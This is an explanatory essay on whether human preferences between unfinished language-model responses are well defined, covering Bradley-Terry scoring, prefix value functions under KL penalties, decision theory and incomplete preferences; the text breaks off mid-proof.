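# Are human preferences over unfinished text well defined?

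## What it means to compare two unfinished texts

A prefix preference is a judgment that one unfinished response is better than another. Such judgments matter for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because several common methods score a response before the model has finished writing it. These scores make sense only if one unfinished response can be better than another. They are usually also meant to rank responses as people would, but it is not obvious that people have settled preferences about unfinished text.

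Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to pay off a loan early or invest the money. One possible response starts with opening A, "Pay it off. The reason is", and another starts with opening B, "It depends on two numbers." Most people could pick one if pressed, but it is harder to say on what basis they would choose and whether they would make the same choice a week later.

### Tokens, prefixes and completions

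A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) defines a language model as a rule that takes any sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. To produce a response, a computer draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and draws again, until the sequence counts as a finished message, typically marked by a special end token.

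A prefix is the part of a response from its first word to some cut-off point. Opening B is a whole sentence, but it is still a prefix because the response continues after it. A completion is a finished response that begins with a given prefix, and every prefix has an enormous number of completions. The continuation policy is whoever or whatever writes the rest, and it is described by the probability it gives each completion. A language model's probability for a completion is the product of the probabilities it gives the remaining tokens in turn. If three tokens remain and their probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the completion has a probability of 0.18. The continuation policy could be the model that wrote the prefix, a later version of that model, a different model or a person, and the same prefix may lead to different completions under each.

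### From comparisons to scores

Developers commonly adjust language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators read a prompt and two finished responses and choose the one they prefer, which gives a whole-text preference. A reward model learns from many such choices to score any response, and further training pushes the language model towards responses that score well.

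The step from choices to scores usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one text to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(text 1 preferred to text 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and e is about 2.718. Suppose two finished answers to the loan question score 3 and 2. The difference is 1, e^−1 is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the higher-scoring answer wins about 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 103 and 102 would give the same prediction. Equal scores give an even chance, and a difference of 3 gives about 95 in 100. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Chess ratings work similarly, using the gap between two players' ratings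 to predict one player's chance of beating the other.

Xu and colleagues give the standard derivation of this curve. Each text has a base score that everyone shares, and each person adds a private deviation to each score, drawn at random from a roughly bell-shaped distribution called the Gumbel distribution. Each person then picks the text with the higher total. A figure of 73 in 100 may therefore describe a population in which 73 people in 100 prefer one text, or equally well a single person who wavers between the two, and the formula gives no way to distinguish these cases.

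People can also compare items that are unfinished. In an early and influential study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare one- to two-second clips cut from longer stretches of behaviour by simulated robots and in Atari games. With language models, people usually compare whole responses instead. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the common reward model design, which takes a prompt with its full response and produces one score at the last token.

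### Why anyone scores a text before it ends

Three uses require a score before the response is finished. A prefix-level signal is any score or label given to an unfinished response for one of these uses.

The most direct use is choosing the next words during generation. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that rates each candidate token by adding the logarithm of its probability under the language model to a weight times the score of the prefix with that token added. After "It depends on two", the word "numbers" might get a higher total than the more likely "things" because the prefix ending in "numbers" scores better. The weight determines how far the score can override the model's probabilities. Other systems choose among longer pieces. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) describes a method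 for models that answer questions about images. The method samples several short continuations of a partial response, scores each, keeps the best and repeats.

In the usual training setup, described in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), every token receives zero reward until a checker marks the finished answer right or wrong. To tell which parts of a long answer deserve credit, a developer needs to estimate how good each prefix was. Process reward models give a score at the end of each reasoning step, but that score can measure two different things. Lambert describes labels that mark a step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and notes that such a label need not show whether the solution is on the right path. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), the score is the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the problem and the steps so far. A true but useless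 step can be labeled correct and still receive a low probability.

The third use is abandoning a weak response early. Best-of-N is a simple method for getting good answers by generating many responses, scoring them all and returning the best. It takes a lot of compute, and most of the text is thrown away. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, save much of that compute by scoring responses partway and halting the low scorers. In their illustration, a user asks how to break into someone's bank account. The opening of a refusal scored 2.92 and the opening of an explanation scored −1.88. The finished versions scored 8.19 and −0.50, so stopping the explanation early would have lost nothing. Sun and colleagues warn that the order will not always hold, since a text may continue in an unexpected way and reward models are normally trained on full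 responses.

Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, apply the idea to mathematics problems. They reject candidates after as few as 32 to 64 tokens of a reasoning step, and report using 1.4 to 9 times less computation without losing accuracy. Mathematics problems have known answers, which can be used to check whether rejecting candidates early reduced accuracy. The loan question has no answer key, so the only available standard is what people prefer.

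### Four readings of "which is better so far?"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) characterises a preference as a subjective, comparative evaluation, in which an agent prefers one thing to another. It notes that whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they want to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture. A prefix is also material, and the question "which is better so far?" doesn't specify what the material is for. The question can mean at least four things, and openings A and B show that the answer can depend on which is meant.

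Comparing two openings may mean predicting which will end better. That prediction depends on the continuation policy, which is how the rest of the text gets written. A careful writer would follow opening B with the loan's interest rate and the return the user could expect from investing, then compare the two and give advice, while a careless one would give two numbers that don't help the user decide. Nikulkov (2026) adopts this reading in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, where he defines a prefix's score as the expected final reward given the text so far. He adds that the score depends on the continuation policy and does not capture the prefix's intrinsic quality.

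The question may instead be which opening could end best. Rashid and colleagues give an example whose numbers can also be applied to the loan. Suppose opening B is equally likely to lead to an excellent answer scoring 6 or a useless one scoring −6, while opening A always leads to a decent answer scoring 4. B's average is 0, so A ends better on average. But B could end best, because its highest possible score is 6 and A's is 4. The two rankings are opposite, even though both follow from the same judgments of finished answers.

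A reader may instead take the question to mean which text reads better now. Opening A gives a plain recommendation but breaks off mid-sentence, while Opening B is grammatical but noncommittal. The reader then has to decide how much the broken sentence should count against A. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* notes a similar problem when machines score text. A text cut at an arbitrary token can score lower merely because the cut left a word incomplete, even if its content is better.

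Finally, the question may be which opening the reader wants to see continued. Someone might think A is better written and still ask for more of B, because A already includes its verdict and B doesn't yet include the two numbers. The reader only has to be curious about B and need not expect it to end well.

An annotator asked only "which is better so far?" has to choose one of these interpretations, and the recorded answer doesn't show which one.

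### What "well defined" requires

Prefix preferences are well defined only if every pair of prefixes has an answer, a condition philosophers and economists call completeness. "They are equally good" counts as an answer, but "I cannot compare them" does not. Christiano and colleagues let their raters give either reply when comparing video clips, and left the incomparable pairs out of the data. The resulting reward model still gave every clip a number, so it ranked pairs that people had declined to rank.

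The answers must also contain no cycles. A cycle can arise when a different feature decides each comparison. A reader might prefer A to B because it is more direct, B to a third opening C because it is more careful, and C to A because it is friendlier. No set of scores can reproduce this pattern, because A would have to score above itself. A Bradley-Terry fit still assigns each opening a score, and if the three preferences are equally strong, the scores are equal, just as they would be if the reader were indifferent.

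Because the Bradley-Terry model treats choices as partly random, it is reasonable to expect someone asked to compare the same two texts repeatedly to choose each with steady odds, even if their answers vary. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that someone who picks one response in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference. But even judgments of finished text can be unstable. One annotator in their data rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale.

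A reader should also give the same answer when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. For example, a reader who says that A is better than B should say that B is worse than A. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) calls this principle invariance and reports that people often violate it. The principle applies only once the meaning of "better" is fixed. "Which will end better?" and "Which reads better now?" are different questions, so a reader can answer A to one and B to the other without violating invariance.

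The last requirement is that prefix preferences have a fixed relation to whole-text preferences. Once the final token is added, a prefix is a finished response, so at a minimum it should be ranked as people rank finished responses. For earlier prefixes, some rule has to connect the two kinds of preference. For instance, prefixes could be ranked by the average score of their completions under a named continuation policy. Without a rule, a developer could follow prefix preferences that were complete, steady and free of cycles and still not know whether the finished responses were getting better. Coherence means that prefix preferences agree with one another and with whole-text preferences under a stated continuation policy.

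These standards are demanding, and preferences over finished text do not fully meet them. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert cites John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1940s theorem that preferences can be summed up in a single number if they satisfy a few axioms, which imply that the preferences are complete and contain no cycles. Lambert thinks human feedback satisfies essentially none of these axioms. Prefix preferences would therefore stand apart only if they did markedly worse than whole-text preferences, or failed in a way that whole-text preferences do not.

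Four views of what a prefix preference is differ on that point. On the forecast view, preferring an opening means expecting better completions from it, so the preference is only as definite as the continuation policy and the whole-text preferences behind it. On the partial-ranking view, some openings are better than others, but many pairs have no ranking. On a third view, readers can judge the words already on the page without guessing at the rest. On the constructed-preference view, for which Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of behavioural research, people often have no ranking until someone asks, and then form one from whatever the question brings to mind.

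## The view that a prefix is worth what its completions are worth

A user who asks about a loan will act on the finished answer, so an opening matters to them mainly because of the answer it leads to. On the forecast view, a preference between prefixes depends only on how good each possible finished response would be and how likely each one is to follow.

Developers have practical reasons to like this view, since they already collect preferences over whole texts and know the continuation policy exactly when their own model will write the rest. The view also explains how two people can agree about every finished answer but disagree about an opening, which happens when they expect different endings.

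### Three ways to reduce many completions to one number

Let p be a prefix, y a finished response that begins with p, and r(y) the score of that response. Let π(y | p) be the probability that the continuation policy π turns p into y. The expected-completion value is the average score, with each completion weighted by its probability:

V_avg(p) = Σ π(y | p) r(y)

The value of a prefix's completions is the right measure of the prefix when an unchanged model will finish the response and the user will receive the result. Controlled decoding, an earlier method that Rashid and colleagues criticise, trains a model to predict that value and uses the predictions to choose tokens.

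The best-completion value ignores the probabilities and takes the highest score still within reach:

V_best(p) = max r(y)

Scoring a prefix by its best completion suits a system that can search through the completions and return the best one. Nobody can check every completion, so Rashid and colleagues train their scorer on a local rule that a prefix's score must equal the highest score among the prefixes one token longer. Following that rule to the end of the text leads to the best finished response. They prove that a scorer that satisfies the rule exactly never ranks a prefix of the best response below any other prefix.

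The soft value comes from the way developers usually train models on preference scores. A model trained only to maximize the score can start producing strange text, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the model as it was before this training. The penalty is a positive number β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved, so a larger β penalizes the same move more. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its reference probability, averaged over the responses that the new model writes.

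The best trade-off between score and penalty has a simple form, which Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, set out. Multiply each response's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. A model writes one token at a time, though, so it needs a number at every prefix to steer it towards this result. That number is the soft value:

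V_soft(p) = β log E[exp(r(y)/β)]

Here E is the average over the reference model's completions of p. The best model gives each next token its reference probability times exp(d/β), where d is how much the token raises the soft value. Cohen and colleagues show that the soft value approaches the average value of the reference model's completions as β grows, and the value of the best completion as β shrinks towards zero. Steering token by token serves the same goal as training on whole responses because, as *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes, penalties on each token are equivalent to one penalty on the full text when later tokens are not discounted.

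Cohen and colleagues work on programming problems, where a solution scores 0 if it passes the tests and −1 if it fails. With only two possible scores, the expected-completion value and the soft value rank prefixes identically, because both rise with the chance of passing. The two values can rank prefixes differently only when finished responses can get more than two scores, as answers to the loan question can.

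In the example from Rashid and colleagues, A always ends at 4, and B ends at 6 or −6 with equal chance. Because A has only one ending, its average, best score and soft value are all 4. B ranks below A by its average, which is 0, but above A by its best score, which is 6. Half of e^6 plus half of e^−6 is about 201.7, and B's soft value at β = 1 is the natural logarithm of that, about 5.3, so B also ranks above A by soft value.

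B's soft value is close to 6 because the best model under this penalty would choose the good ending over the bad one more than 99.99% of the time. The penalty for turning a coin flip into a near certainty is log 2, or about 0.7, so the soft value is about 5.3.

These rankings also depend on how likely B is to end well. A is still worth 4 in every row below.

| Chance that B ends well | B's expected-completion value | B's soft value (β = 1) | B's best-completion value |
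|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −6.0 | −0.9 | 6 |
| 10% | −4.8 | 3.7 | 6 |
| 50% | 0 | 5.3 | 6 |
| 90% | 4.8 | 5.9 | 6 |

If q is the chance of the good ending, B's average is 6q − 6(1 − q), or 12q − 6, which exceeds 4 when q is above 5/6, or about 83%. The soft value at β = 1 is higher for B when q is above about 13.5%, and the best-completion value is higher for B whenever the good ending is possible. The soft value also depends on β, the penalty on departure. With even odds, it is higher for A once β rises above roughly 2.96.

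### Why this ranking has no gaps or cycles

If the score of every finished response and the continuation policy are fixed, every prefix has exactly one expected-completion value. For any two prefixes, either one has a higher value or they tie, so every pair can be ranked. If A's value is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's, so the ranking cannot contain a cycle. The same argument works for the best-completion value, and for the soft value once β is fixed.

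The link to whole-text preferences needs no extra assumption. A finished response has only itself as a completion, so all three values reduce to r(y) at the final token. The argument does require the average to exist, which it might not if texts could run forever or scores could grow without limit. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) assumes a finite vocabulary, bounded length and bounded rewards. Ordinary chatbots meet the first two conditions.

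All of this requires a score r(y) for each finished answer y. If a reader cannot compare two finished answers, or ranks finished answers in a cycle, there are no scores to average, so the prefixes have no well-defined values either.

The average also depends on how much better one finished answer is than another, not just on their order. If the excellent answer scored 20 instead of 6, the order of the three endings would be the same, but B's average would rise to 7 and B would beat A. Bradley-Terry scores include the sizes of the gaps, but these are estimated from how reliably people choose one answer over another. If two answers are identical except for a typo in one, nearly everyone will pick the clean one, so the fitted gap will be large even though the typo hardly matters to anybody. A developer who averages such scores is assuming that reliable choices reflect large differences in value.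 The soft value depends on the same assumption, but the best-completion ranking doesn't, because it uses only the order.

### A prefix as a proposition

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave this kind of averaging a general footing in *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965. In Jeffrey's theory people have preferences between propositions, which are claims that may be true or false, such as "it will rain this weekend". A proposition can come true in several ways, and some are better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the formula:

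Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) P(pᵢ | p)

Des is desirability, the pᵢ are mutually exclusive ways for p to be true that together cover every case, and P(pᵢ | p) is the probability of pᵢ given that p is true.

"The response begins with 'It depends on two numbers'" is a proposition of this sort, and its completions are the ways it could be true. Jeffrey's formula then makes the prefix's value equal to the expected value of its completions. These ways can be grouped as coarsely or finely as one likes, so a developer can average over finished responses or over possible next tokens and get the same result, provided that each longer prefix is also valued by averaging over its completions.

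The theory's distinctive requirement is the averaging condition. If two propositions cannot both be true, the value of "one or the other" must lie between their values, and strictly between them if they differ. The value of a prefix must therefore lie between those of its best and worst extensions. A reader who likes "It depends on two numbers" more than every possible way of continuing it violates the condition, whatever they expect to come next. This makes the condition useful for testing, since the tester doesn't need to know what the reader expects.

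The best-completion value stays within the permitted range but breaks the strict part of the condition, because a prefix with extensions worth 6 and 4 gets the full 6. The soft value meets the condition completely. Ranking by soft value is the same as ranking by the average of exp(r/β), so it amounts to applying Jeffrey's theory to transformed scores that exaggerate differences at the top. A reader could therefore pass every averaging test whether they average the original scores or the transformed ones.

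Consistent judgments don't reveal a reader's expectations either. In the 1960s the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that preferences which meet the averaging condition and several others fit some combination of desirabilities and probabilities. According to the encyclopedia, the fit may not be unique. Two sets of probabilities can fit the same preferences but differ on which of two propositions is more likely. Bolker's theorem also requires preferences over a vast range of either-or combinations, of which prefixes are a small part. It is much easier to work out a ranking of prefixes from expectations and scores than to infer the expectations and scores from the ranking.

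### Separating what people want from what they expect

If people's judgments of prefixes mix their goals with their expectations, a developer would want to extract the goals. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) show when that is possible. They consider a person choosing between clips of behaviour, such as a few moves by a robot.

In their opening example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly, and each step carries a penalty of 1. One clip has a penalty of 1 and takes the robot to the left edge, while the other has a penalty of 2. Two people who want the same thing can prefer different clips because they have different beliefs about the grid. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer the longer clip, while someone who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer the clip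 that ends at the edge.

The partial return, which adds up the rewards within each clip and stops there, favours the cheaper clip whatever the person believes. A model based on regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best decisions, does take beliefs into account, but it needs them to be correct. If the person wrongly thinks that the grid wraps around and the learning system knows that it doesn't, the system will conclude that the person likes the left edge for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy propose the bootstrapped return instead:

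bootstrapped return = rewards within the clip + V(final state)

V is the person's own estimate of what will follow, and it may be wrong. A false belief about the edge then affects V but does not distort the reward function.

Their theorem rests on two axioms. The first, reward representation, requires that some reward function captures the person's preferences between complete futures, including gambles over them. The second, alignment, requires that the person has one picture of how things continue, and prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the complete future this picture assigns to the first clip over the one it assigns to the second. In that picture, the long-run share of time the robot spends in each state must also be the same wherever it began.

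The alignment theorem has two parts. First, if both axioms hold, some reward function and some V together reproduce the person's preferences between clips through the bootstrapped return. Second, whenever a reward function and a V reproduce those preferences, the reward function alone ranks complete futures as the person would. The proof works because the person's beliefs about the future change the recovered rewards only by a constant, and subtracting the same constant from every reward doesn't change the ranking.

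Marklund and Van Roy tested the idea with two simulated people on a 5 × 5 grid. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner, but only one believed that it could pass through walls and come out on the other side. The learning system recovered the shared goal from either person's choices. With short clips that ended in different places, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the estimates of the future were larger relative to the rewards, and faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the estimates then cancelled out.

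In text, a response to the loan question gets its score at the end, so the rewards within an unfinished response are all zero. (We can meet the long-run condition by treating every finished response as moving to one shared "done" state.) The bootstrapped return of a prefix is then just V, the expected-completion value under whatever continuation the reader has in mind. If annotators compare only unfinished openings, their choices reflect the reward only through V, and a developer cannot tell a preference for careful answers from a belief that B will lead to one. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming preferences over all clips, including those that run to the end. A developer who wants to separate goals from expectations in text therefore has to collect judgments of finished responses as well. The shortcut that sped up learning on the grid is also unavailable, because two different prefixes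 never end in the same state.

The alignment axiom also assumes that people judge a clip by imagining what comes next. Whether readers do that with text is an empirical question.

### When the ranking depends on who finishes

An obvious objection is that this view makes "better" depend on who writes the rest. A careful writer might bring opening B to its good ending 90% of the time, and a careless one half the time. B would then average 4.8 with the careful writer and 0 with the careless one, so the same text would beat A with one writer and lose to it with the other.

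Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, ran into this problem with mathematics. They score a reasoning step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the correct answer when a chosen model, the prover, takes over. A very strong prover is a poor choice because it solves the problem even after a useless step, such as a restatement of the question, so good and useless steps seem to make no difference. A very weak prover is also a poor choice because it fails after both. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time after one step and 5% after another. If it may try four times and keep a correct answer, its chances rise to 59% and 19%, and the gap widens from 15 to 40 percentage points. With a hundred tries, both chances are above 99% and the gap almost disappears.

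The most useful provers in the experiments were moderately strong, and some provers weaker than the model being trained also helped. Searching with the resulting scores was more than 8% more accurate than generating full solutions and then ranking them, and 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient. The choice of finisher clearly matters, but developers can test and justify it.

A ranking can also depend on something and still be well defined. Which of two routes is quicker depends on whether the traveller walks or drives, but the question has an answer in each case. Judgments of finished texts likewise depend on beliefs. The philosopher Schwarz explains in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that desirability stops depending on beliefs only for a maximally specific possibility, one that leaves nothing open. A finished answer about a loan leaves open whether the user will follow the advice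 and what interest rates will do next year, so someone who calls it good is partly forecasting. Prefixes leave more to forecast, but the difference is one of degree.

The objection has more force against the way people collect prefix judgments. An annotator who sees two openings usually doesn't know who will finish them, and two annotators with identical tastes may assume different writers. The policy can also change after the judgments have been collected. Nikulkov notes that a reward model trained on a fixed dataset learns the continuations in that dataset, while reinforcement learning keeps changing the model that writes them. In his tests, this shift did no more damage to scores in the middle of a response than to scores at the end. That is reassuring for that method, but it doesn't help an annotator who has to guess who will finish the text.

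A reader might take the opening "It depends on two numbers" as a sign that a careful person is writing, and so expect a good ending. But if a decoding system forces the same words on a careless model, the model stays careless. Schwarz describes the general distinction, which comes from causal decision theory. Desirability uses the probability of an outcome given that something is true, and choiceworthiness uses the probability that the outcome would follow if someone made it true. The two agree for a known language model with fixed settings, because its next-token probabilities depend only on the text so far. They can differ for a reader who doesn't know the writer, and a developer choosing tokens needs choiceworthiness.

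### Whether the reference model belongs in the value

Rashid and colleagues argue that a prefix's value should in principle be independent of the reference model, because RLHF is meant to improve that model and it makes no sense to do so with a value that depends on it.

They are right that the reference model's average can mislead. Opening B's value of 0 is an average over endings written by the unimproved model, but the improved model will write the ending. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to start with A or B, and β is 1. The best model under the KL penalty would choose B about 79% of the time. A decoder that used expected-completion values instead of soft values would choose B less than 2% of the time. With best-completion values it would choose B 88% of the time, which is much closer to 79%.

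This doesn't mean we can ignore the reference model. Suppose that B's good ending has only one chance in a thousand under the reference model. The best model under the penalty would now choose B less than 1% of the time, but a decoder using best-completion values would still choose it 88% of the time. If that decoder kept steering, it would usually reach the good ending and gain 6 points. But making that ending nearly certain incurs a KL penalty of about 6.9, which is more than the ending is worth. The difference is B's soft value of −0.9.

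*Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) gives the soft value of a prefix p as β log Σ π_ref(u | p) exp(Q(p, u)/β), where u runs over the possible next tokens, π_ref is the reference model and Q(p, u) is the value of continuing with u. This value depends on the reference model's probabilities for the next token and for every token after it. Rashid and colleagues' decoding rule includes the reference probability of the next token, but their best-completion value leaves out the probabilities of all later tokens.

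So their principle holds for a developer who wants the highest score and doesn't mind how far the model moves. It fails for KL-regularised generation, where the developer is also trying to control the distance from the reference model. The charge of circularity is also weaker than it looks, because in the formula from Cohen and colleagues the improved model comes directly from the reference model's own soft values. Zhang uses ordinary expected values under the current model to define a small improvement step, which the developer can repeat as the model changes. But Zhang shows that this step generally has a different target from the best whole-response trade-off, and warns that ordinary expected values cannot in general replace soft ones.

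On 100 summaries of Reddit posts, the best-completion method from Rashid and colleagues had an average reward of 2.05, against 1.15 for controlled decoding. On 50 dialogues, the averages were 1.80 and 1.24. These results fit their complaint that averaging over the reference model's completions undervalues promising prefixes, although the two methods also train the scorer differently. Average reward also leaves out the KL penalty for departing from the reference model, so the experiments don't settle whether the gain was worth that departure.

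The best-completion value also becomes less useful for comparing short openings as the text gets longer, because almost any opening can still lead to an excellent text. "Pay it off. The reason is" could continue "the one people usually give, but the right answer depends on two numbers", and go on to match anything that B might become. Given enough room, most short openings have nearly the same value, close to the maximum. Distinguishing a likely recovery from a merely possible one requires the probability that somebody will write it, which depends on the continuation policy.

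The simple formula for the soft value assumes that the model can steer every uncertain event if it accepts a penalty. The model can steer its own tokens this way, but not outside events, such as the interest rate that a chatbot looks up halfway through its answer. Zhang therefore proves the formula only for text where the chosen tokens determine the next state, and shows that it can fail when tools return random results.

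The exact value is also unavailable in practice, as *Collab* (2025) says of the optimal value that guided decoding requires, so developers approximate it. Sampling completions is a natural approach, but rare endings can dominate the soft value. In the one-in-a-thousand case, a hundred sampled completions of B would miss the good ending about nine times in ten, giving an estimate of −6 instead of −0.9. An annotator sees only the opening, without any sampled completions.

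## The view that only some unfinished texts can be ranked

If an annotator doesn't know who will finish the text, there is no continuation policy to average over. On the partial-ranking view, the annotator should rank a pair only if the same text would be better no matter who finishes it, and leave other pairs unranked.

The clearest case is when one prefix dominates another, meaning that its worst completion is better than the other's best. Suppose three prefixes each have two possible completions. X's completions score 2 and 9, Y's score 5 and 6, and Z's score 0 and 1. X and Y both dominate Z, because their worst completions score higher than Z's best. Neither X nor Y dominates the other, because one of X's completions scores lower than both of Y's and the other scores higher.

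An unranked pair is different from a tie. If X and Y were exactly equal, fixing a typo in X should make it better than Y. But if the fix raises X's scores to 2.1 and 9.1, X could still end above or below Y, so the pair stays unranked. Dominance can't produce a cycle, because an opening in a cycle would have to end better than itself.

Dominance is the extreme case of a model by the economist Truman Bewley. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) explain in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* that a person in this model may have a set of probabilities in mind, and prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under all of them. If the set contains every possible continuation policy, Bewley's rule is the same as dominance. Knowing more about the writer shrinks the set, so more pairs can be ranked. If the writer brings X to its good ending at least 60% of the time, X averages at least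 6.2 and beats Y. If the writer does so at most 40% of the time, X averages at most 4.8 and loses to Y. Once only one policy is left, expected-completion value ranks every pair.

Strict dominance ranks almost nothing in real text, because any opening, however good, could continue with three paragraphs of nonsense, and that completion would be worse than the best completion of a poor opening. The view is therefore useful only if annotators can rule out implausible writers. Opening B of the loan answer was better than opening A when a careful writer continued them, and worse when a careless one did. An annotator who finds both writers plausible should leave the pair unranked, but one who can rule out the careless writer should choose B.

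### Aumann's defence of incomplete preferences

Economists often define rational preferences as complete and free of cycles, which would make it irrational to leave a pair unranked. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory that drops completeness. He thought that completeness, like other axioms of the theory, describes people inaccurately, but he also found it hard to accept as a standard for them. A choice may concern a situation the person will never face, or be too complex for intuition to handle, or the person may have only rough preferences. Someone might prefer cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, prefer the gamble if the odds are switched, and be unwilling to name the exact odds at which their preference changes. An annotator could likewise be sure that X is better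 if an expert continues it and worse if a beginner does, without being able to say how skilled the writer must be for X to be better.

Aumann's theory still uses utility numbers. If a person prefers one option to another, the preferred option gets the higher number, but a higher number no longer implies a preference. Many different sets of numbers can therefore represent the same person's preferences. For example, scoring X, Y and Z by their worst completions gives 2, 5 and 0, and scoring them by their best gives 9, 6 and 1. Z is last under both scorings, as dominance requires, but Y is above X under the first and below X under the second.

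In Aumann's model, the gaps in a person's ranking come from their tastes. The probabilities are known, but the person values the outcomes in several ways and prefers one option to another only when all of them agree. Cailloux and Destercke (2018), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe a common version for options with several qualities. It uses two rankings and accepts a preference only where both support it. A reader torn between directness and caution might have no ranking of two *finished* loan answers, and naming the continuation policy wouldn't help.

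Nielsen and Rigotti tested whether gaps in people's rankings come more from uncertainty about the odds or from imprecise tastes. They asked 639 people to rank simple gambles, such as one that paid $2 if a dictionary's word of the day was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. Participants could answer that they didn't know how they ranked a pair. About 39% did so at least once, but such answers made up only about 3% of all comparisons. Among new participants who were told the exact probabilities, 37% gave that answer at least once. Uncertainty about the odds therefore explained little, and Nielsen and Rigotti attribute most of the gaps to imprecise tastes. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* suggests a larger role for uncertainty about the odds. When the probabilities were unknown, about half of its subjects chose as a variant of Bewley's model predicts. That experiment inferred gaps from patterns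 of choice instead of asking about them, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Another of Nielsen and Rigotti's treatments hid some of the payoffs, which makes it more like a comparison of unfinished texts. When two gambles had the same hidden amount and differed only in whether the visible amount was $14 or $8, 94% of participants had a preference. When the visible amounts were both $14 and the hidden amounts could differ, 36% said they couldn't rank the gambles, 51% called them equal and 13% preferred one. Two openings of similar quality with unknown endings are more like the second pair. The analogy is imperfect because an opening often helps readers predict the rest of the text, while the visible part of a gamble doesn't help participants predict the hidden part.

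### What a forced choice records

If an annotator has no ranking of X and Y but has to give an answer, the recorded answer may be random, or it may depend on the order of the texts on the screen or on whether one opening happened to stop at the end of a sentence.

Forcing an answer also seems to make choices less consistent. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022), people chose among up to five headsets at a time. Some had to pick one, while others could pay a small cost to postpone the decision. The second group's choices were generally more consistent. For most people who sometimes postponed, a model with incomplete but cycle-free preferences also fitted their choices better than the standard model of rational choice did.

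Nielsen and Rigotti likewise found far more violations of transitivity, the condition that rules out cycles, when people had to choose than when they could decline. About a third of these violations came from pairs that the same people had called equal or unrankable. But participants also reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated when free to decline, so a "don't know" option removes only part of the noise. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports both gaps and cycles, which makes it harder to argue that the preferences left after removing the gaps will be orderly.

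A Bradley-Terry model can turn forced answers into preferences that nobody has. Suppose annotators choose the corrected version of X over the original 95% of the time, but split evenly when comparing either version with Y. No scores can reproduce this, because the even splits require both versions to have the same score as Y, and therefore as each other. If each pair appears equally often, the best fit predicts that the corrected X beats the original 79% of the time, the corrected X beats Y 66% of the time, and Y beats the original 66% of the time. The fit understates the one real preference and adds two that the annotators don't have. Adding more annotators with the same response rates doesn't change these predictions.

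### Can a general rule fill the gaps?

Kannai and Peleg (1984), in *A note on the extension of an order on a set*, showed that no rule can satisfy two mild conditions and also rank every pair of prefixes by their possible endings without using probabilities.

The first condition, the Gärdenfors principle, is that a set gets better when you add an item better than everything in it, and worse when you add an item worse than everything in it. (Some later papers call this condition "dominance", which is different from the dominance defined above.) The second is monotonicity, which requires that if one set is better than another, adding the same new item to both must not reverse their order. Kannai and Peleg proved that with six or more items, no complete and transitive ranking of all the non-empty sets meets both conditions. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (2021) notes that rankings meeting both do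 exist for five or fewer items.

To prove this, number the items 1 to 6, with 6 the best. The two conditions first imply that a set is exactly as good as the pair of its worst and best items. For example, adding 2 and then 3 to {1} improves it each time, so {1, 2, 3} is better than {1}. Adding 4 to both sets shows that {1, 2, 3, 4} is at least as good as {1, 4}. Similarly, adding 3 and then 2 to {4} makes it worse each time, so {2, 3, 4} is worse than {4}, and adding 1 to both sets shows that {1, 2, 3, 4} is no better than {1, 4}.

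Now compare {4} with {2, 5}.

- Suppose {4} is better. Add 1 to both, and {1, 4} is at least as good as {1, 2, 5}. Since only the worst and best items count, {1, 2, 3, 4} is at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. But the larger set has an extra item better than all the rest, so it must be better.
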